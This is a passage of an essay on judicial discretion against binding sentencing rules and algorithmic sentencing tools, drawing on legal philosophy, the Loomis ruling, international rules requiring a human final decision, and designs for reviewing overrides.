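Raz's argument depends on the system being better than the judge. For the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, the case for rules also depends on who should have the power to decide. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalization, one that people follow even where it doesn't serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops some careful 15-year-olds and lets through some reckless 17-year-olds. If the police let every 15-year-old who seemed careful drive, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb, and the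 real rule would be to drive responsibly, as judged by each officer.

If a judge could set aside a sentencing guideline whenever she thought it unjust, she would pass the same sentence she would have passed without it. Her colleagues would do likewise, and the differences between judges that guidelines were meant to reduce would remain. Schauer advises anyone who wants judges to have more freedom to imagine it being used by a judge whose values they dislike, and gives the example of Antonin Scalia, the conservative Supreme Court justice.

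Schauer asks people to judge a procedure by its whole record. Suppose judges who follow the rules make six mistakes in a thousand cases, and judges who follow their own sense of justice make ten. Pointing to one of the six does not show that the rules should be abandoned. This argument is persuasive if the mistakes are alike, but less so if the six always fall on the same sort of person, as the errors of the crack ratio did, or if they are much more serious than the ten.

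### The gap

A judge could accept all this and still be certain, in one case, that the rule is wrong and that breaking it would do more good than harm. Alexander (1991) argues in *The Gap* that she may be right to break it, and that the authorities may be right to forbid her. She has to consider only her own case, while the authorities have to consider every judge who would use an exception. If judges would apply the exception wrongly more often than rightly, it's better not to have one.

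In the invented example, a commission would have a good reason to ban overrides, because overrides would make 95 sentences worse and correct 30. A judge dealing with one of the 30 would have a good reason to override, but she would feel just as sure about the 95, so she couldn't tell from her confidence which kind of case she had.

Alexander points out that a rule would have almost no force if it required judges to follow the guideline unless, all things considered, they shouldn't, since they would have done that anyway. Schauer preferred to give rules a fixed extra weight, so that a judge may depart from them only when the reasons are especially strong. The English test, which allows departures when the interests of justice require them, works in roughly this way.

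Alexander replies that a smaller gap remains. Suppose a rule has an extra weight of five, and the reasons for breaking it outweigh the reasons for obeying it by three, even after the judge has counted every good the rule does. Because three is less than five, the rule still requires her to obey, although the balance of reasons favours breaking it.

Schauer also suggested punishing officials who break a rule only if they turn out to be wrong, but then punishing them severely. An official would then break the rule only when she was almost certain she was right. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, extra blame makes bail judges too timid. Schauer's proposal would make that blame a deliberate policy. Alexander doubted the proposal would work, because it might still let through too many mistaken violations, and because people are reluctant to punish somebody who honestly thought she was doing right.

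Schauer (2005), in *Imposing Rules*, argued that the standpoints of the people who impose rules and the people who follow them diverge more than is commonly appreciated. A judge who wanted to give an 18-year-old four years for dealing crack, when the statute required ten, may have been right to try. The appeal court that reversed him may also have been right, if it had good reason to think that judges with the same freedom would do more harm than good overall. Philosophers usually imagine that the person who breaks the rule bears the consequences. In sentencing, the judge breaks the rule but the defendant serves the ten years after the reversal, so a divergence that is only awkward for officials can be very hard on him.

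Obeying a court's rulings raises the same problem. Alexander (2026) recalls that he and Schauer argued that people should obey Supreme Court rulings they believe mistaken, rejecting a view held by Thomas Jefferson, Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. Paul Cassell, the judge who sentenced Angelos, did what Alexander and Schauer would have wanted when he followed a precedent that he thought left him no choice.

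### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Another objection to following the system is that people should answer moral questions for themselves. It is sensible to believe a mechanic who says your brakes are worn out. But if she adds that selling the car to your brother would be wrong, and you accept this without any idea why, something seems to be missing. Philosophers have called such deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", according to *A plea for moral deference*.

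One explanation, defended by the philosopher Alison Hills, is that people should try to understand why something is right or wrong, and taking somebody's word gives them only the conclusion. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) also discusses whether trusting others on moral questions might harm a person's character. Sarah McGrath's explanation is that someone who defers can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath, 2026) defends this against Paulina Sliwa, who thinks badly chosen examples have misled philosophers, and Timothy Williamson, who thinks philosophers have taken their own culture's liking for independence to be a moral truth. McGrath also tests the rival theories on cases where the adviser is a machine.

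These are good reasons for a judge to keep thinking about justice, but weaker reasons for her to override a system. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that a person can do well to accept reliable advice even if she understands less than she should. The offender's main interest is getting the right sentence, and he would gain little from a worse one that his judge understood better.

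More importantly, the judge still thinks the sentence is unjust when she imposes it. Raz's theory allows this because it restricts what people act on, not what they think. If she believes that judges who follow the guideline treat people more fairly overall, she also understands why she is following it. She can tell the burglar why she isn't the one to decide, but not why his crime deserves five years.

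*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that moral deference seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to an equal. If so, deferring to a real expert should seem less suspicious. A system built from thousands of past sentences is a better guide than any one judge to what judges usually do, but the dissenting judge disputes that this makes it an expert in justice.

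### The judge as instrument

Even if following the system is the better policy, a judge may not want to be the person who sends a man to prison unjustly. The legal philosopher Michael Moore asks whether it can be moral for a judge to be the instrument of an immoral result. The objection has force because the man would not go to prison that day without her order.

Schauer replies that this means imagining a single ideal judge making a single decision. He adds that if every official had a duty never to be the instrument of injustice, police officers and intelligence agents would have it too, and few people would want them to act on it whenever they disagreed with their orders. Anyone who thinks judges are special has to explain why they would make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the rules.

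A judge who worries about her own part in injustice should also count the injustices she would cause by overriding the system. In the invented example there are 95, and she would be more fully responsible for those than for the sentences the system chose. Most people would still blame her more for imposing a sentence she believes is wrong than for making an honest mistake. But an offender serves the same extra months either way, so avoiding personal wrongdoing and protecting prisoners from unjust sentences can require different decisions.

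### Radbruch's limit

Almost nobody thinks a judge should follow every sentencing law, whatever it requires. Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his university chair, tried to say where a judge's duty to follow the law ends. His *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946) discusses Puttfarken, a justice department clerk who informed on a merchant, Göttig, for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death. After the war, another court sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who sentenced Göttig were murderers.

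Radbruch thought that even a bad statute provides legal certainty, and that certainty is itself part of justice. He concluded that a judge should apply an unjust statute unless its conflict with justice "reaches such an intolerable degree" that the statute has to give way. He admitted he couldn't draw this line more sharply, but he drew a clearer one around statutes that don't even attempt justice and deliberately betray equality, which he thought were not law at all. One of his examples was Nazi decrees that threatened the same punishment, often death, for the slightest crimes as for the most serious.

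By this standard, the statute that gave Angelos 55 years was probably still law, because Congress was trying to deter people from dealing drugs with guns, however badly it set the sentence lengths. Whether the result was intolerable is harder to say, though Cassell came close to describing it that way. An ordinary disagreement about whether a robber should get four years or five involves nothing close to an intolerable result.

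After the war, Radbruch argued that a higher court or new legislation, rather than each judge, should decide which statutes were too unjust to apply. Yet he wrote that a judge should aim at justice even if it meant her death, and he found it painful to accept fear of death as a defence for those who had applied Nazi statutes. He was much easier on executioners. He thought an executioner's whole duty was to carry out the sentence exactly, so he didn't blame executioners for failing to check whether a sentence was lawful, or for failing to resign.

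A binding sentencing system makes a judge's job more like an executioner's, because she carries out a sentence that someone else has determined. But on Radbruch's view she can't excuse herself as an executioner can, because she is responsible for knowing whether what she applies is law. She keeps that responsibility even when a machine calculates the sentence.

Radbruch blamed the German legal profession's helplessness on the belief that "a law is a law", but his own example suggests otherwise. According to the prosecutor he quotes, the statute on high treason covered nothing Göttig had done, so the judges who condemned him had stretched the law rather than followed it too faithfully. Giving judges discretion doesn't protect defendants when the judges share the regime's aims.

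The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to saying that such statutes were never law. He discussed the case of a woman who had denounced her husband for remarks about Hitler, and who argued after the war that she had acted lawfully. (Hart relied on an inaccurate report, so the case is better treated as hypothetical.) He thought it would have been more honest to punish her under a new, openly retroactive statute, with full awareness of what this sacrificed (Gross, 2021). A judge who takes Hart's advice will say that a cruel sentencing statute is the law and that she will not apply it, rather than claim that it means something milder than it does.

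### Refusing, resigning and evading

A judge who can't in good conscience impose a sentence, and has no legal power to depart from it, can refuse openly. In 2012 Michael Hogan, a federal judge in Oregon who was about to retire, had to sentence two ranchers, Dwight and Steven Hammond, for setting fire to public land. The statute required five years. Hogan said that this would shock the conscience, and gave Dwight three months and Steven a year and a day. The appeal court reversed him, and both men, who had already served the shorter terms, went back to prison. President Trump pardoned them in 2018. Hogan's refusal didn't work, but he refused publicly and gave his reasons, and a higher court could review them.

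Open refusal can be dangerous under a dictatorship, though perhaps less often than judges later claimed. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a German judge responsible for people under legal guardianship, protested to the justice minister about the killing of disabled patients, forbade hospitals to move his wards without his consent, and accused a senior official of murder. The regime forced him to retire and otherwise left him alone. This is only one case, and a judge who refused to impose a death sentence for treason might have fared worse.

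By resigning, a judge can avoid imposing sentences he or she believes unjust without breaking the law. J. Lawrence Irving, a federal judge in San Diego, resigned in 1990 because he could no longer bring himself to impose the sentences the law required. In 1993 two senior judges in New York, Jack Weinstein and Whitman Knapp, took a smaller step and announced they would stop hearing drug cases. Such protests attract attention but don't help the next defendant, who gets another judge, quite possibly one with fewer doubts.

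The judge can also impose the sentence and say publicly that it is wrong, as Cassell did, with little immediate benefit to Angelos.

Because all of these so often fail the defendant, some judges and juries have cheated instead. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital crime, and juries regularly valued much more expensive goods at 39 shillings. A modern judge could falsely find that a robber hadn't brandished his gun, or that a sullen defendant was deeply remorseful. The juries saved people from hanging, and it would be hard to tell those people that the juries should have been more candid. Where the punishment is monstrous and open refusal would achieve nothing, evasion may be the best option left.

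A judge's lie to the system is much harder to justify when the sentence is only too long and the country has appeals and pardons. Nobody can check whether the judge was right, or whether she does the same for defendants she dislikes. The lie also makes the rule look milder than it is, so its makers have less reason to change it. If the system learns from past cases, it will learn from the false entries too, and will treat the next robber who waves a gun and admits it more harshly than the one whose judge lied for him.

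## How should a sentence that seems unjust be reviewed?

A judge who enters a false fact to avoid a harsh sentence is reviewing that sentence in secret. An open review needs rules about who may change the sentence and who checks the change. Most courts and governments that have dealt with sentencing software have started from the simpler rule that a human must make the final decision.

### The Loomis ruling

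The best-known ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and gave Loomis six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

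Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected that Northpointe kept its weights secret, that the scores described groups of people and not him, and that the software took his sex into account. Loomis thought being a man might count as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of sex either way because it thought this made the scores more accurate.

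The court upheld the sentence. Loomis couldn't examine the weights, but he had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could check those answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

But the court limited what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

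These limits are hard to apply, partly because the court also let judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison. Suppose two men are about to go to prison for identical burglaries, and the judge diverts one of them because his score is low. The other goes to prison for his burglary, but he is treated differently only because of his score. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid prison, whatever warnings the judge has read.

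Loomis's judge had read a warning in the pre-sentence report that nobody should use the risk scores to decide on prison or the severity of a sentence, but he still cited them when he ruled out probation. He later said he would have passed the same sentence without them, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. It may well be true, since Loomis had a long record and the judge believed he had been involved in the shooting. But the lawyers in the dice experiment would probably also have said that the dice made no difference to their sentences. An offender who suspects that an improper factor influenced his judge has to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", which is close to impossible if the judge denies it.

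In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges who consider a risk score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court could then at least review that reasoning.

The ruling also mentions that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account, and encourages them to override it. An expected rate is useful because an office that never overrides the tool is probably not reading the files. But the rate can't show whether the overrides are right, since the better and worse bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their algorithm about equally often.

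The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Who has the last word elsewhere

Virginia made the principle law in 2025. A human, either the judge or another responsible official, must make every decision about bail, sentencing or parole.

Under the European Union's AI Act, software that helps courts interpret facts or apply the law to a case counts as high-risk. Its makers must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They may not apply to some of the systems that constrain judges most, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Thomsen's hand-written sentencing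 program might therefore be exempt from the oversight duty, even though it would leave the judge very little to decide.

South Korea has gone further than most countries in planning for sentencing software. In August 2025, a committee advising its judiciary recommended gradually introducing AI in criminal trials and sentencing, provided that its fairness was verified and judges kept the final review, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). That December, the Supreme Court of Korea adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap, whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Oh, 2026). Oh also reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that no engineer and jurist had written a study together, and that none of the legal studies had evaluated a Korean model.

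Lee Sook-yeon, the Supreme Court justice who chairs the committee, ruled out an AI judge in an interview with the newspaper 서울신문, *첫 이공계 대법관 “AI, 법원에 들어올 수밖에 없어* (2026). She thinks it would be unconstitutional, because Koreans have a right to trial by a judge. She also said the judiciary had so little money for AI that it could complete less than a quarter of the roadmap's 20 tasks.

The Sentencing Commission had 6.6 billion won for sentencing software in 2026, but by the end of September it had spent none of it and had not chosen a contractor, according to 최 (2026), in *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*. The delay gives the Commission time to decide, before the software is built, how judges and defendants will be able to contest its output.

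Korean courts already have a more modest tool, a pilot system that searches precedents and statutes for judges. 이 explains in *판사도 AI 도움받는다…'재판지원 인공지능 시스템' 시범 오픈* that the final judgement and the responsibility stay with the user. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*, a guidebook for Korean judges includes a checklist item on whether the judge made the final decision. A judge could honestly tick that box after accepting the software's answer without much thought.

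International guidance supports the same position. Fortune (2024) reported that courts were adopting generative AI without any real standards when UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, called for guidelines in 2024. UNESCO published its guidelines in December 2025. They contain 15 principles and advise judges not to delegate their mandate to software, according to Rath (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but a national court can turn them into rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court has limited AI to a supporting role and requires courts to disclose when AI has influenced a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

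India has no national rule of this kind for sentencing, but in July 2025 the High Court of Kerala barred the state's trial courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment.

China's courts use far more automation. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe software that finds similar cases and, in some contexts, drafts judgments. The Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI must not replace judges, that its results are only for reference, and that judges carry the responsibility. But some Chinese courts have also used software that warns when a draft sentence departs too far from those in similar cases. If the warning goes to a superior, a judge has a reason to stay close to the average even when the case calls for a different sentence. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame would apply to her as well.

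In Malaysia, the defence lawyer Hamid Ismail objected when a magistrate in Sabah used the new sentencing software in his client's case. He argued that this was unconstitutional, partly because the country's criminal procedure code makes no provision for AI. His objection is about legal authority. If he is right, the magistrate should not have used even a perfectly fair recommendation, although she was free to ignore it and decide the sentence herself.

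### Ways to limit an override

Almost all of these rules let a person make the final decision, but they don't determine how easily she can overrule the system or who reviews her decision when she does. The table compares the main options.

| Design | If the system is wrong | If the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | She can correct the sentence at once | Nothing stops her, and nobody may learn why she did it |
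| Override with written reasons | She can correct it, with some extra work | Others can see a bad reason and challenge it |
| English test | She can correct an injustice, but not a mere difference of opinion | An appeal court can ask whether justice really required the departure |
| Override only towards leniency | She can shorten a harsh sentence but not lengthen a soft one | Her mistakes can only help the offender |
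| Second judge, who hasn't seen the first one's view | Both judges have to notice the fault | One judge's mistake usually goes no further |
| Appeal | A higher court can correct it, unless the rule binds that court too | A higher court corrects large errors and leaves small ones |
| Clemency | A president or monarch can shorten even a mandatory sentence | The same applies, but only for the few who get it |

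Requiring written reasons helps less than one might hope. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on people who have to justify their decisions, and found that this made them think more carefully only under certain conditions. For example, they had to learn before deciding that they would need to justify themselves, and they could not know what their audience wanted to hear. A judge who writes her reasons after choosing a sentence may just get better at defending it.

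In 지디넷코리아's *판결 주체는 누구인가…강민구 변호사가 말하는 사법 AI 조건*, Kang Min-koo, a Korean judge for 36 years, estimates that judges spend 70 to 80 per cent of their effort writing reasons and only 10 to 20 per cent thinking about the outcome. He wants AI to help with the drafting so that they can spend more time on the decision. This is sensible for routine judgments, but if a program drafts the reasons for an override, the requirement to give reasons no longer tests whether the judge has any. Kang also wants judges to be able to understand and verify any sentence range that software suggests, and courts to audit the software regularly.

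English judges may depart from a sentencing guideline only in the interests of justice. This test is less strict than it sounds, because a sentence generally complies if it falls anywhere within the whole range for the offence, which is often wide. Judges can therefore correct many sentences without departing from the guideline, so the number of departures is a poor measure of how often they disagree with it.

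Letting judges override the system only towards leniency suits people who think punishing too much is worse than punishing too little, but it also lowers the average sentence. Suppose the system recommends five years, and half the judges would prefer four and the other half six. If they can override it in either direction, the average stays at five. If they can only reduce the sentence, half the offenders get four years and half get five, so the average falls to four and a half. That is an improvement if the recommendation was too harsh, but makes the problem worse if it was too lenient. English appeals have a similar asymmetry. An offender who appeals against his sentence can't receive a harsher one overall, though the Attorney General can separately ask the court to lengthen some unduly lenient sentences.

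Having a second judge review disputed sentences is the most effective way to filter out mistaken objections. In the earlier hypothetical example, a judge objected to 30 of 50 unjust sentences and 95 of 950 just ones. Suppose a colleague with the same abilities reads those 125 files, and the court changes a sentence only if she also objects.

| | One judge | Two judges who err independently |
|---|---|---|
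| Unjust sentences they object to | 30 | 18 |
| Just sentences they object to | 95 | 9.5 |
| Objections that are right | 24% | 65% |

The court loses 12 good corrections and avoids more than 85 bad ones. It also needs the second judge for only an eighth of the cases. But if she knows that a colleague has objected to every file she gets, she will expect to find something wrong, so the court should mix in some undisputed files and hide the first judge's figure. The calculation also assumes that the two judges make different mistakes. If they share an outlook, and the second judge repeats half of the first's wrong objections, only about 27 per cent of their joint objections are right, which is hardly better than one judge alone.

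In the 1960s and 1970s, federal judges in Brooklyn, Chicago and a few other American cities tried something close to this by forming sentencing councils. Each member read the file and wrote down a sentence before they met to discuss it, but the judge in charge of the case had the final say. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel (1975) estimated that the councils reduced the differences between judges by only about a tenth. One likely reason is that a judge could keep her own sentence even after hearing that her colleagues disagreed. The invented court would do better because neither judge could act alone.

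Appeal has the advantage of already existing. It works well for clear errors, such as a conviction counted twice, but it is poor at correcting a sentence that is a year too long, because appeal courts give sentencing judges considerable discretion. It doesn't help when a statute fixes the sentence. In Weldon Angelos's case, neither the trial judge nor the appeal judges had the power to reduce his 55-year sentence.

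Only clemency or a new law can help someone like him. President Obama shortened 1,715 sentences, many of them for drug crimes, but he received more than 30,000 requests. A prisoner's chance depends partly on whether anybody influential has heard of him, and the decision usually comes years late.

### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

Every design in the table changes one person's sentence. This is the right remedy if the fault lies in that person's case, because somebody entered the wrong number or he had a reason for his crime that few others share. If the fault lies in the rule, correcting his sentence leaves everyone else sentenced under it with the same complaint, as happened when some judges rejected the crack ratio.

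Overrides can even keep a bad rule in place. If judges quietly override the rule whenever it would hurt someone sympathetic, journalists and legislators never hear about its worst results. The rule then applies only to people whom judges didn't like or whose lawyers didn't ask for an override.

However, changing a rule because of one case risks treating other offenders unfairly. Anger about Hogg's sentence could have led the Scottish Sentencing Council to exclude all sexual offences from its young people guideline. This would have prevented another sentence like his, but it would also have applied to a 16-year-old who had touched a classmate at a party. Rule-makers need to consider the other people a new rule would affect, and a judge looking at a single case can't do that for them.

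### Parliament against the Sentencing Council

In 2025, Parliament overruled a sentencing guideline for England and Wales before it took effect. The dispute was about pre-sentence reports, in which a probation officer describes an offender's background and suggests suitable punishments. The Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes the guidelines, had published the new guideline in March. Under it, courts would normally ask for a report on people from certain groups, including young adults, women, people with serious chronic illnesses, sole carers, victims of domestic abuse, and people from ethnic, cultural or religious minorities.

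Supporters thought this would make sentencing fairer, because some minorities tend to get harsher sentences and a report gives the judge information she might otherwise lack. The guideline didn't call for a lighter sentence, and the judge could still order a report on anyone else.

Opponents called it "two-tier" justice. They argued that if two men have the same record and commit the same crime, a court shouldn't be more likely to get a report on one of them because of his ethnicity or religion. A report can persuade a judge to choose a community sentence instead of prison. Robert Jenrick, the Conservative justice spokesman, said the guideline was biased against Christians and straight white men. The Labour justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also objected and asked the Council to withdraw the passage.

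The weak point in the supporters' case is that the guideline could have reduced inequality only if reports affect sentences, and if they do, people outside the listed groups had a fair complaint. The best reply is that courts should get reports where they are most likely to be missing something important. This works well for a carer or someone who is seriously ill, whose circumstances bear directly on what prison would do to them and their families, but it is harder to argue for everyone from a minority. The opponents' principle of treating everybody identically, however, neither explains nor reduces the current differences in outcomes. Ordering a report on everyone who might go to prison would largely satisfy both sides, but the probation service would need many more staff.

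The Council postponed the guideline, and on 19 June 2025 the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act became law. It forbids the Council to base guidelines about these reports on personal characteristics, including race, religion and cultural background, but it doesn't stop a judge from ordering a report on any offender. The Act did remove a default, and defaults can matter a lot, as Kentucky's bail judges showed.

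This correction took about three months, whereas Congress took 24 years to reduce the crack ratio. But Congress had thousands of sentences to learn from while Parliament had none, so nobody knows whether the guideline would have narrowed the differences between groups or produced the unfairness its critics expected.

The Sentencing Act 2026 goes further by requiring the Council to get approval from both the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, and the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, before it issues or amends a guideline. The government calls this democratic oversight. People who dislike a guideline can't vote out the Council, so it's reasonable that somebody they can vote out should answer for it. The Institute for Government, a think tank, objects that the change undermines the Council's independence. A minister worried about headlines could also use the veto to keep a bad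 rule in place, much as Congress did in 1995 when it blocked the American commission's proposal on crack.

### One burglary, step by step

Suppose the young burglar whom the judge pitied comes before a court that uses a simple sentencing system. The system starts at 24 months for burgling a home with people inside and adds six months for each previous burglary. It counts two and recommends 36 months. The judge thinks this is too long.

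She should begin with the entries, because checking them requires no moral judgement. The court records show that the two earlier burglaries are a single conviction listed under two reference numbers, so the correct recommendation is 30 months. There is good evidence for this step, at least in that such errors do happen, as one did in the case of Florencio Rosales-Mireles. The defence should make the same check, which it can do only if the court gives it the entries.

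Thirty months still seems too long to the judge, so she looks for a relevant fact that the system doesn't have. It has no entry for threats, such as the older man's threat to hurt the burglar's sister. The messages containing the threat are on the burglar's phone, and the prosecutor gets a chance to dispute them. The judge confirms that the law lets her count the threat. The bail research gives this step some support. The better judges made good use of facts their algorithm left out, but the worse judges misread such facts. A missing fact should change the sentence only if there is good reason to think it matters.

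Then she asks who else her objection would cover. She would shorten the sentence of anyone who had burgled a house under a threat like this, however unpleasant he was in court, so the threat is a reason to depart from the recommendation in this case, and perhaps to change the rule later. She also thinks 24 months is too high a starting point for any burglary. That objection applies to every burglar, so if the guideline binds her, she shouldn't reduce the starting point for this man alone, though she can report her view to the people who set it. This distinction between the two objections comes from philosophical argument, and no experiment has shown that judges who draw it pass better sentences.

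She can't tell from the threat how many months to take off. She writes down 20 months as the right sentence. A colleague who has read the corrected file, but has seen neither the recommendation nor her figure, writes down 22. The court imposes the average, 21 months. There is a strong statistical case for averaging independent judgements, but no court is known to have tested this exact procedure.

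In her written reasons, the judge says she took nine months off the burglar's sentence because he had acted under a proven threat, and that she would do the same for others in his position. She doesn't mention that he cried, because it played no part in her argument. An outsider can't tell from her reasons whether his crying affected her, and would have to compare her sentences for many threatened burglars, some of whom had cried and some of whom hadn't.

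Finally, the court sends its reasons to the commission that maintains the system. American federal courts already send the Sentencing Commission a form with the reasons for each sentence, so this step is practical. Suppose that in one year the commission hears of 40 burglars who got shorter sentences because they had been threatened. Whether the system should take threats into account depends on how many burglars were threatened in total. If there were 42, nearly every judge thought the threat mattered, but if there were 400, most judges kept to the recommendation. The form therefore has to record a proven threat even when the judge follows the system, or the commission will learn only of the cases where the judge disagreed with it.

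If the commission decides to add the factor, it can first run the new rule on several years of old files to see whose sentences would change and by how much. It would also have to decide what to do about burglars who had been threatened and are already in prison under the old rule. When the American commission changed its method of weighing LSD, it let prisoners apply for shorter terms. A burglar whose judge never thought to ask about threats would need the same chance.
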